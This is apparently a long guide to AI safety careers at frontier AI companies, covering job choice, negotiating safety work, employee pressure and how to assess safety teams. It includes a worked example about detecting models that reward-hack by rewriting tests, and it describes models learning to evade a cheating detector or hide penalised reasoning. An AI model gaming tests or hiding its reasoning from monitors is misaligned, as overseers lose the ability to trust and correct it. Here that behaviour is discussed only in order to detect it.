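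The first result changes sign, to +0.1, if the runner-up would contribute 0.5 instead of 0.7, and few applicants could detect that difference. If there is an even chance that the safety job would stay empty, the expected result is the average of the first two cases, +0.2.

The sum also leaves out where other applicants end up working. An applicant who takes the outside job displaces someone there. If that person would have achieved 0.3, the applicant adds only 0.1 by taking the job, and the first result rises to +0.2. The runner-up for the company job may do good safety work somewhere else after being turned down, or may leave the field because funding is scarce.

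80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. An offer is some evidence that the applicant will do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. Both points count against taking a harmful job, because a better engineer does more harm in it. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work, even if somebody else would do it. Safety teams may be less short of people than the rest of the company, since far more people want to join them than they can hire.

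### What the published advice recommends

80,000 Hours published its guide to these jobs in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024, after events at the companies had made it more concerned. The revised guide sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress toward transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. It advises against general research, product and business roles unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to be enthusiastic about the company's success. The people it considers a good fit understand the risks very well, are less sensitive than average to social pressure, and can afford to leave. (The guide discloses that a co-founder of the organisation's largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.)

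By late 2026, 80,000 Hours' advice had become much more urgent. Its *What should you do next?* tells employees of frontier AI companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". In October, according to its *Archive* (2026), podcast host Rob Wiblin told these employees to ask whether their current project is their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement or make it less dangerous, and to move immediately if it isn't. His colleague Luisa Rodriguez used to answer "yeah, maybe" when people asked her about switching to AI safety. On 30 November, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, she told listeners who were waiting for the right moment that they should switch now.

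Rodriguez thinks AI development could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. If so, an applicant should give little weight to skills and contacts that will only become useful in five years, and waiting a year in training before transferring to the safety team would use up most of that time. If she's wrong, people who rushed into unsuitable jobs will have given up years of better preparation. An applicant who is unsure should probably prefer a job that lets them do useful safety work from the first month.

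In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu was more concerned with which company people choose. He thought Google DeepMind might well build the most capable models, since it has a lot of talent and owns its computers, whereas Anthropic rents its computers and could lose access to them. But he thought too many safety researchers might go to Anthropic because it has the stronger safety culture and is a more pleasant place for them to work. He had heard that many joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind.

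Commenters reasonably objected that strong researchers may achieve more working together in one place, and that Anthropic probably gives each of them more compute. One commenter, who had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the cultures of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought Google DeepMind's was beyond fixing. Another answered that published alignment research is useful wherever people do it. They were partly discussing different benefits, since a researcher who mainly wants to publish needs compute and good colleagues, while one who hopes to change the company needs it to be open to one person's influence.

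Xu thought the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably mattered less than the choice between a frontier AI company and an outside group. He warned that after an AI disaster the public might see former company staff as "corrupted", much as some climate activists see people who worked for oil companies. A commenter pointed out that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all moved from AI companies to respected government or nonprofit posts. Xu replied that he meant a future change in opinion, so their careers are weak evidence against his warning.

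Others besides Remmelt advise engineers to refuse all these jobs. They add that anyone good enough to get an offer could do high-quality research elsewhere. They also doubt that a newcomer could act as a whistleblower, because companies keep the most alarming information for senior staff and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. In terms of the sum, they put the contribution close to zero and the spillover and outside option high. Their point about outside work is the most persuasive. AI control, which aims to keep models from causing harm even if they are misaligned, began outside the companies, at Redwood Research, and the companies adopted it later.

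But someone inside the company still has to implement a technique developed outside it. The person who listed reasons for and against before joining a safety team pointed out that an outside researcher has to hope the right people read a paper and act on it, while an employee has a manager whose job includes persuading those people.

### Five ways to tilt a role

An applicant who decides to take a job has several ways to increase the amount of safety work in it. Nobody seems to have counted how often each one fails, so the last column is a judgment based on how these companies work.

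| Method | Who has to agree | Cost to the employer | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope before signing | The hiring manager, and whoever allocates compute | Hours and compute promised in advance | The manager leaves or a launch takes priority |
| Choose projects with low spillover | The direct manager | Little, if the project was already on the list | The product team takes the useful part and drops the rest |
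| Work on a project in spare time | The direct manager, and usually legal or security staff | Little money, but some risk of leaks | Nobody maintains the result |
| Create a safety post in a training team | The team's manager, and whoever approves new posts | A full salary, and some delay to training | The post turns into ordinary quality control |
| Transfer to a safety team | Both managers, if there is a vacancy | A trained engineer, and the search for another | The old team asks the engineer to wait until after the next launch |

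An applicant has the most bargaining power after receiving an offer and before signing it, because the company has decided it wants them and may fear losing them to a rival. A promise of "time for safety projects" is too vague to be useful. A better email from the hiring manager would read: "You will spend one day a week on detecting reward hacking, with access to the training records and 1% of the team's compute. We will review this every quarter, and it still applies if you change managers." The email may not be legally binding, but it will make the promise harder for a new manager to deny.

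An employee needs less permission to choose projects than to use any of the other methods. 80,000 Hours judged in 2024 that building larger models contributes most to dangerous progress, and that fine-tuning and applications contribute less. An engineer could therefore reduce spillover by moving from building larger models to fine-tuning or applications. That ranking is less reliable now, because reinforcement learning after the initial training has become a major source of new capabilities. It's safer to judge each project separately, using the questions about spillover drawn from the history of RLHF.

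Some safety projects also cause more problems for the employer than the engineer expects. Rohin Shah told Wiblin that model development has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety will have unexpected effects on the others. A manager who asks for a long trial may therefore have a good technical reason.

Spare-time projects usually need approval if they involve the company's models, code or data. Contracts also commonly give an employer rights to inventions related to its business, which for an AI company covers most AI safety research. 80,000 Hours suggests a better arrangement, in which a researcher or engineer spends part of their working time with a safety-focused research group. Their manager has to agree, but colleagues in the group can then keep the project going when that person is busy.

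A safety post inside a training team gives an engineer more time for safety work but leaves the training manager in charge of promotions. If the engineer also had a manager on the safety team, with a say in pay and performance reviews, it would be easier to report a finding that delays training.

An employee can change their job most by transferring to the safety team. The training team will usually replace an engineer who leaves, so the benefit is roughly how much more that engineer adds to the safety team than its next-best candidate would have. Anyone who wants to transfer can ask both managers for a date and treat a second postponement as a refusal.

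### What research on job crafting shows

Psychologists have studied how employees change their own jobs, though mostly outside AI companies. Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton called this "job crafting" in *Crafting a Job* (2001). It includes changing which tasks people do, whom they deal with and how they think about the work. Some of the hospital cleaners they described did only what the job required, while others talked with patients and visitors, timed their work to help the nurses, and saw themselves as part of the patients' care.

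The cleaners show that people with the same job title can do noticeably different work without a manager redesigning the job. But the article proposes a theory and illustrates it with examples, so it doesn't measure how much of a job people usually manage to change.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Rudolph and colleagues, also called *Job crafting*, combined 122 samples totaling more than 35,000 workers. People who did more job crafting tended to be more engaged and more satisfied with their work. Most of the studies relied on workers' own answers to questionnaires, often collected at a single time, so the link may exist because engaged workers craft their jobs more. The questionnaires asked about things like seeking feedback or taking on new challenges, which most employers welcome, so the results are weak evidence about whether an engineer can spend a fifth of the week on a project that might delay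 the product.

The third kind of job crafting, changing how people think about their work, is also a risk here. A hospital cleaner may well do the job better after seeing it as patient care, but an engineer who sees ordinary model training as safety work may feel much happier without reducing any risk. It would help to keep a simple record of hours spent, code in use and decisions changed, and show it to a friend outside the company twice a year.

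### An engineer who wants to catch cheating models

Suppose an engineer builds reinforcement learning environments, which set a model tasks and score the results. In one environment, the model must repair a faulty program and gets full marks if the program then passes a set of tests. The model can cheat by rewriting the tests, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

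Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or even manipulate people to get them. The engineer wants to know how often models do this in her environments. Before signing, she got an email promising her one day a week for this work, access to the training records and a little compute.

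She builds a detector with two parts. It runs extra tests that the model has never seen, and it asks a second model to read what the first one did. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 attempts pass the original tests, 300 of them by cheating. If the detector flags 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the honest passes, it produces 240 correct flags and 114 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the flags are correct. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 30 hours, or nearly four weeks of her safety time. She should check a sample and ask for help with the rest.

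She wouldn't know the 80% in advance. Only about 1% of the unflagged passes are cheats, so checking 100 of them by hand would turn up about one. It's quicker to plant some known cheats among the attempts and count how many the detector finds, though the detector may do worse on tricks nobody thought to plant.

So far she has needed only her manager's support, some compute and permission from whoever keeps the records. Her manager likes the results and wants to use the detector in training, penalising the model whenever the detector flags it. That would make the product better, but Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

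Suppose the number of correct flags then falls from 240 to 24. The model may now cheat only 30 times, with the detector still catching 80% of the cheats, or it may cheat 200 times and have learned to hide all but 12% of them. The engineer can't tell which from the detector's count alone, and so needs a second detector that nobody uses in training, preferably one that works differently and that the safety team controls.

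Keeping the detector out of training means her manager gives up a direct way to improve the next model's score. She should get agreement on how the detector will be used before there is a launch date to protect. They could agree, for example, that if it finds cheating in more than 2% of successful attempts, someone outside the training team will review the run before it continues. If the manager doesn't have the authority to promise that, the request goes to the research lead.

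Most of her counterfactual effect probably comes from this second detector. The company would want to repair faulty tests anyway, since a model learns little useful from cheating and the repairs have considerable capability spillover. Another engineer might well have made them a few months later. It is less likely that anyone else would have added a separate measure that obliges someone to act.

If the project works, she has a good argument for a permanent safety post on the training team. If launches keep taking up her safety day, she can apply for a transfer and show the safety team a working detector. She should set a date at the start for deciding whether to transfer, since a busy team can always find a reason to wait another month.

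### Pay, equity and colleagues

The engineer also has to judge her own job fairly while the company pays her. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", meaning pay so high that people stay longer than they think they should. The company often gives people their shares in stages, for example over four years, which rewards them for staying at least the first few years and can make every month feel like a bad time to leave.

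Shares also give staff a personal interest in the decisions they are supposed to question. An engineer with $2 million in company shares would lose $100,000 if a safety delay cut the price by 5%. Investors don't always react that way, and they didn't when Anthropic announced its training delay, but fear of a loss can influence someone before they speak. An independent evaluator may also hesitate to hire someone who still owns the shares. The money can also help if it pays for a year without a salary or goes to a good charity.

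Social pressure is harder to measure. 80,000 Hours notes that most employees are honest about the good they think the company does, but that people who believe in its decisions are more likely to work there. Over time, a newcomer may worry less about the risks because their colleagues don't seem worried. They may also hear better arguments than they knew before, so changing their mind isn't always a mistake. A person can test this by asking which new fact changed their view, and whether it would convince a well-informed friend who doesn't own shares in the company.

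The guide recommends keeping friends, savings and intellectual influences outside the company. Before joining, it would also help to write down what would make the job not worth keeping, such as two quarters without safety work, and to give a copy to one of those friends. The friends may be biased too, since people who are frightened of AI can admire someone for resigning whether or not it reduces the risk.

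### Objecting from the inside

An employee with little control over their own project may still influence the company by objecting. 80,000 Hours calls this being part of an organisation's conscience, and treats it as a bonus rather than a main reason to take a job. It thinks objections often won't make a difference and can backfire. Bad arguments can make caution seem unconvincing. A high performer's criticism usually counts for more, so for most of the year the best preparation is to do the assigned job well.

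In July 2026, AI company employees argued for slowing down in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Dario Amodei gave an essay nearly the same title. That suggests the employees' idea had reached the head of at least one company, but it doesn't show that the letter changed his mind, because the attack on Hugging Face and a prominent resignation happened in between.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, key staff who remained there publicly endorsed the view that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). One of them, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Employees at several companies talked in encrypted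 chats and at private dinners, and some urged executives to pause development. In a staff meeting that week, Sam Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

Signing a letter carries little risk when hundreds of colleagues sign too, but that also makes the letter easier to ignore. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the letters they had signed. A letter would probably be more effective if the signatories asked for something an executive could grant within a month, named the person responsible and said what they would do if the answer was no.

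Wiblin thinks staff pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort involved. He thinks it works because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear losing staff and failing to hire new ones. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI employees had a small success when they raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in response.

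Employees can only object to what they know about. Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had been quietly promoting, under which only the US Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model. Any halt would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans or incident reports. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to distrust the federal government with broad powers, but objects that promoting the draft privately made it hard for staff to intervene. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws. Wiblin considers the proposed changes too small and asks employees to keep up the pressure.

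Organised employees could have more influence than individuals. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that AI researchers are in an unusually strong position because companies can hardly replace them, so an employer would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave. It also says that US labour law protects even two workers who act together over workplace conditions, and that unions at rival companies could agree to slow research with less antitrust risk than their employers would face.

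Bargaining with the company is plausible for a dozen leading researchers and much less so for a new engineer. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at once in October. Whatever its real reason, a small group can't assume it is safe from dismissal. A strike over the general danger of AI may lack the legal protection that a strike over working conditions has. If AI models take over more of the research, the companies will need their researchers less, so people who plan to bargain have reason not to wait too long.

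### Leaving for an outside evaluator

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier AI company to spend too little on safety. He doubts governments will find the will to restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what the most advanced models do. He adds that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. At METR he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

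Josh Engels left Google DeepMind around the same time. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that both men were moving into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems.

Their departures had different aims from Coxon's. Coxon's resignation drew public attention, including from senators, but he can resign from Anthropic only once. Benton's move also changed his daily work and gave METR someone who knows from the inside how a safety team works. Within about seven weeks, METR had a team with employee-level access to Anthropic's models, so moving to an evaluator doesn't necessarily mean losing insight into the company.

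The calculation at the beginning also applies to leaving. With the numbers in the first case, the replacement contributes 0.7, compared with the safety researcher's 1.0, so the company loses 0.3. The researcher achieves 0.4 outside, for a net gain of 0.1. If the company can't fill the post, it loses the full 1.0. The researcher still achieves 0.4 outside, and leaving avoids 0.1 of spillover, so the net harm is 0.5. Someone thinking of leaving can reduce that harm by first training a successor and handing over working code.

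Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the staff coalition, asked those who remain to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". If the most worried people all leave, the remaining staff may find it easier to agree that nothing is wrong. But someone who has asked for safety work several times and still has neither the time nor the access to do it gives up little by leaving.

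## How to judge a safety team before joining it

Applicants can sometimes tell before joining that a company won't give them the safety work they want, but the evidence is scattered and the company chooses most of what outsiders see. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to look for costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, and to rely less on the company's statements or its staff's opinions. Applicants can judge a single team in the same way. For example, a launch that the team delayed is better evidence than anything on its careers page.

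### Seven indicators

The indicators in the table cover most of what went right or wrong for safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

| Indicator | What it shows | Where to look | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the team's work | Whether results reduce a risk or end as papers | System cards, research blogs, people on product teams | A result that changed a product or a training run, at some cost to the company |
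| Compute and staff received | What the company gives up for safety | Interviews, staff profiles | Amounts requested and received in each of the last four quarters |
| Decision rights | Whether a warning can stop anything | The company's safety framework | A dated case in which the team held something up against a senior manager's wishes |
| Choice of research | Whether the team can study a problem before it becomes urgent | Papers, recent recruits | A project that no product team wanted and that still has funding a year later |
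| Freedom to publish and speak | Whether outsiders would hear about a problem | Publication list, contract, whistleblowing policy | A paper that embarrassed the company and whose authors still work there |
| Retention of experienced staff | Whether people who know the company well think the work is worth doing | Farewell posts, former members | Where the last few senior leavers went, and why |
| Record on dated promises | Whether the company keeps its word when that becomes expensive | Old versions of frameworks and announcements | A promise that the company kept on time although it hurt a launch or a budget |

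All seven signs can mislead. Papers are the easiest to count and probably the least informative, because a long list doesn't show that anyone at the company acted on the results. A technique that reaches the product is better evidence, but the product team may have wanted it to help sales.

A company can inflate its safety headcount by counting content moderators, who review what users write, along with researchers who study whether models deceive people. In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on teams that mainly do safety research, with each person counted once. It also asked for a description of the work that separated product safety from longer-term research. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+", and all the work it described was product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic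 named many teams but gave no numbers. An applicant can ask a hiring manager the same questions.

A team's share of compute is hard to interpret when nobody specifies the total, which was part of the problem with OpenAI's 20% pledge. Even an accurate figure is hard to judge without knowing how much the team asked for, and a team may get everything it asks for because it has stopped asking for much.

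A safety team's decision rights may be weaker than they sound. A team that "reviews" every release may have no way to stop one, or may never have tried. Informal influence may be lost when the leader who has it leaves.

A manager who says the team is free to choose its research may mostly be describing their own freedom. Someone who joined in the last year will know how much freedom new members have.

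A company's written policy on speaking out can be better than its behaviour. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but its reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. A short publication list can make a team look worse than it is, since slow vetting may be holding up good papers.

Resignations mean little without the reasons for them. An applicant could learn far more about what a new member would have found at OpenAI from Jan Leike's complaint about compute than from Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move to a healthcare team. Growth can also hide departures. If a team of ten loses five people and hires 20, it has more than doubled, but half of the people who knew how to get things done have gone. Low turnover isn't always a good sign either, because unhappy people can stay for pay they would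 lose by leaving.

A company that promises little can easily have a clean record. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented everything its safety framework required. The reviewers complained that the framework doesn't make clear who has the authority to decide, and they and the company could both be right. Outsiders also can't check a promise unless it has a date. They know that xAI was late updating its safety policy only because the first draft set a deadline.

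### What the public ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public documents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai also answered the survey, but the institute could not verify their answers.

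Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then graded the companies. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. The table shows the results for the five companies most relevant here.

| Domain | What the experts looked at | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
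| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | Written rules for finding and handling severe risks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling much stronger AI | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
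| Governance and accountability | Legal structure and whistleblowing | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, incidents and lobbying | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | Average of the six domains | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

The overall letter grades are less precise than they look. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In 2026 it scored 2.28, which is a C in the results table but still a C+ in the text beside it. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators within a domain, and not every expert graded every domain. Their individual grades are confidential, so a reader can't tell whether they agreed on a C or were split between a B and a D.

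Not returning the survey can also affect a company's grade. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in the first edition for which it didn't return one. Its safety work had probably got worse, given what former employees said that winter, but the Future of Life Institute admits it has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure.

A bigger gap for someone choosing a team is that none of the index's 37 indicators covers how much compute a safety team receives, who chooses its research or how long its people stay. The index is more useful on decision rights. The 2026 edition recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and it found no clear answer to which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives. Both points would be good to ask about in an interview.

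SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates only companies' written safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores aren't due only to a demanding standard.

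Governance had the most room for improvement. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive whose job is to manage risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. But the scores reflect whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company follows it. A team with real influence at a company that writes short documents would score badly.

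A third rating, AI Lab Watch, is now mostly of historical interest because its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, last updated it in September 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic ranked first on it in 2024, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind.

All three ratings therefore put Anthropic first, and the 2026 index ranks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order as AI Lab Watch did two years earlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research. The ratings also rely heavily on what companies publish, which favours a company that publishes a lot.

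Mistral, the French company that came last in July, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so the objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards away. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, or why Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which also release open models, scored more than twice as high.

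Other companies disputed some points in their survey answers. Reviewers thought that payments from Google DeepMind limited the independence of its outside testers. The company said it pays testers to compensate them fairly for their time, whatever they conclude. Another survey question was whether companies had trained their models to excel at dangerous tasks before release, to see the worst the models could do. OpenAI hadn't done this with GPT-5.5, and argued that testing a version that rarely refuses was enough for a model whose weights it doesn't release, presumably because outsiders can't retrain it freely. An applicant for a testing job could ask the team whether it agrees with OpenAI's argument.

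Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer, similarly named safety index on 1 December. It instead measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index may help a customer choose a model, but a company could score well with a good filter and no safety research.

### Reading a system card

An applicant can read a system card, also called a model card, for signs that the safety team's work changed something before release.

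The clearest sign that a company acts on its safety tests is a published result from before a change alongside one from after it. Suppose one model card reports that a model helped with 3% of prohibited requests. Another reports that an early version helped with 22%, that the company retrained it and delayed the launch by nine days, and that the final version helped with 3%. The two released models are equally safe on this test, but only the second card shows that somebody acted on a bad result. Since a launch may be delayed for reasons unrelated to safety, the applicant can ask who wanted the nine days and who objected.

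A comparison with the previous model is weaker evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra refused far more prohibited cyber requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show whether the tests led to any change in Astra itself.

The following checks take about an hour with a long card:

- Does the card say what the company did when a model reached a threshold? A new safeguard, a narrower release or a delay is a decision. "We will continue to monitor this" usually isn't.
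- Did the company test the version it released? Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card didn't mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but a reader of the card couldn't have known about them.
- When did the outside tests finish? By OpenAI's account, external testing of its model ended only after a period of broad use inside the company. Those tests could still change the public release, but they came too late to affect most of the internal use.
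- Who wrote the summary of the outside tests? OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have the final say over what their cards include, so it helps to look for the testers' own reports. METR has published one on OpenAI's work and said that the company's review didn't alter its conclusions.
- Does the card describe a test that the model failed and the company couldn't fix? A card with no unsolved problems is more likely to be incomplete than to describe a perfect model.

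An evaluator may be missing from the list of testers for an innocent reason. METR, for example, was short of capacity and busy with a longer project at OpenAI, so it didn't evaluate GPT-5.5.

Some of the best evidence appears outside the card. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some released models during training. This could teach a model to hide what the grader penalizes, as training against a cheating detector could. The company said it had fixed the faulty part of the training and found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor. This is OpenAI's own account, but it shows somebody was looking for the problem and could get the training changed.

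A card can also look dull because the team did its job early. If a safety researcher prevented a flaw six months before the tests, the card will show only a pass, so a candidate has to learn about that work from people.

### Questions that ask for events

A question like "Does leadership take safety seriously?" tends to get a yes that is sincere but tells the candidate nothing useful. Questions about something that happened on a particular date are harder to answer vaguely.

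1. Which of the team's results last changed a model, a safeguard or a launch, and what was different afterwards?
2. What did the team finish in the past year that nobody used?
3. What was the last compute request that the company refused, and what happened to the project?
4. Which open post on the team has been vacant longest, and why?
5. What was the last release that the team delayed, and by how many days?
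6. When did the company last go ahead against the team's advice, and did anyone write down the reason?
7. Who proposed the last project the team started, and who ended the last one it dropped?
8. When did the team last put its own research aside to help with a launch, and for how many weeks?
9. Which paper took longest to get permission for publication, and what did the authors have to remove?
10. Who last criticised the company's safety practices where colleagues could hear, and what is that person working on now?
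11. Where did the last three experienced people to leave the team go?
12. Which promise to the team fell due this year, and did the company keep it?

Some good answers sound bad at first. For example, a manager who can describe a refused request in detail, including why the refusal was reasonable, probably runs a team that makes ambitious requests and is given reasons when they are refused. "We've never had to delay a release" may mean that the team finds problems early, or that it can't delay anything. A candidate who hears this can ask for an example of a problem the team found early.

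An applicant should ask the hiring manager most of the questions first. Three or four of them are then worth repeating to a recent recruit and to someone on a product team that receives the safety team's results. The applicant has learned something important if the manager remembers a nine-day delay that the product team has never heard of.

Former members can speak more freely, though anger or company shares may bias what they say. What they know also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as a leader of its safety research in its survey answer, and he left in July, the month the index came out. The most useful former members are probably those who left for another safety job within the past year and those who moved to a different team in the same company.

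A candidate should first ask a former member whether an agreement limits what they can say, because someone who has agreed not to criticise the company may sound content even if they have complaints. One company told the Future of Life Institute that it has non-disparagement clauses only where it and the employee have each agreed not to criticise the other.

Current staff usually can't discuss unreleased models, the company's total compute, model architectures, unpublished results or the reasons for a colleague's dismissal. Many of the questions still work with a small change. An applicant can ask whether the team got more than half of the chips it last requested, rather than how many it has, and how long a paper was delayed, rather than what it contained. It's better to ask these questions in official interviews than in private chats, because an employee who answers privately could get into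 trouble, and the applicant will need the trust of future colleagues.

If an interviewer still can't answer, the applicant can ask whether the company would answer under a confidentiality agreement after making an offer. One refusal means little, but if nobody can describe a single event from the past year, the applicant has no evidence that the team has influence and should probably assume it has little.

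### Two offers

Suppose an applicant has two offers and has scored both teams from 0 to 4 on each of the seven indicators. The large team has 60 people and plenty of compute, but it can only advise. The small team has six people and little compute, but under its company's rules, no model can be released until the team agrees.

| Indicator | Large team | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the team's work | 3 | 3 |
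| Compute and staff received | 4 | 1 |
| Decision rights | 0 | 4 |
| Choice of research | 4 | 2 |
| Freedom to publish and speak | 3 | 2 |
| Retention of experienced staff | 3 | 3 |
| Record on dated promises | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

The large team scores two points higher. But the applicant doesn't yet know what happened the last time the small team refused to agree to a release. The company may have waited, or an executive may have overruled the team the same afternoon.

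Suppose the applicant mainly wants to keep dangerous flaws out of released models. On the better-equipped large team, they would find four serious flaws a year that nobody else would have caught, and the company would fix one in four, or one a year, before release. On the small team they would find only two. The company would fix nine in ten of those flaws, or 1.8 a year, if it respects the team's refusals, but only one in four, or 0.5 a year, if executives overrule the team. The small team is the better choice if the company would fix more than half of the flaws the applicant finds there.

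The total doesn't reflect any of this. The small team scores 18 if its decision rights are real and 14 if they are worthless, so the large team wins with 20 either way, even though the choice should depend on whether those rights are real. Adding the scores assumes that extra compute can make up for lacking the power to stop a release. For this applicant, multiplying the two would be closer to right, because a flaw reaches the customer if nobody finds it or nobody fixes it.

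The choice could reverse again if the large team's company follows the team's advice half the time. The applicant would then get two flaws fixed there each year, slightly more than on the small team, even if the small team has real decision rights. Someone who wants to publish research for other companies to use should probably choose the large team however often its company follows the team's advice.

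The overall grade in a public rating has the same weakness. Anthropic's 2.66 combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety. For an applicant who worries mainly about losing control of AI, the B+ doesn't make up for the D+.

It is more useful to keep the scores separate and write down, for each offer, the one fact that would change the decision. The applicant can then use the remaining interviews to try to learn that fact.

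### Terms to get in writing

Once the applicant has chosen, the answers from the interviews can become terms of the job. The most useful ones to ask for are:

- the research area, and who may change it;
- a minimum amount of compute each quarter, in chip-hours or as a share of a named budget;
- the name of the person who decides pay and promotion, and whether that person is also responsible for a launch date;
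- a decision on each paper within a fixed time, such as 30 days, with reasons for any refusal;
- the outside groups the employee may talk to, on which subjects and through which apps;
- a written reason whenever the company overrules a safety recommendation from the team;
- a meeting about the job within a month if the company merges or closes the team;
- what happens to the employee's shares after they resign, and confirmation that they won't have to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

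Few applicants will get all of these, and a first job may come with only one or two. The terms on shares and non-disparagement deserve priority because they are hard to change later and determine how freely the employee can leave. A lawyer should read them. The company may be happy to put the others in an email, since most are easy to agree to if it already intends to do what the manager described. If the manager won't write down something they said confidently in the interview, the company may not intend to do it.

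### Signs that it is time to leave

The conditions for leaving that an applicant writes down before joining, and copies to a friend, should be specific enough that the friend could tell whether each one has happened. For example:

- Safety work takes up less than half of the employee's hours for two quarters in a row.
- The company refuses the team's compute requests three quarters running and never explains why.
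- It releases a model against the team's written objection and gives no reason within a month.
- It abandons a promise that persuaded the employee to join, without announcing the change.
- Half of the team's most experienced members leave within a year and give the same reason.
- A manager tells someone to hide a safety finding or make it sound less serious.

For the first five, the employee can raise the problem with someone who has the power to fix it, allow 60 days, and resign if nothing has changed. The deadline gives a decent manager a fair chance and stops the discussion from lasting a year. An order to hide a finding is more serious, and the employee should talk to a lawyer about whistleblower protection before resigning or confronting anyone.

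The employee may have good reasons to revise the list as the company and the risks change. They should do it with the friend who holds the copy, and preferably not in the same month that one of the conditions is met.
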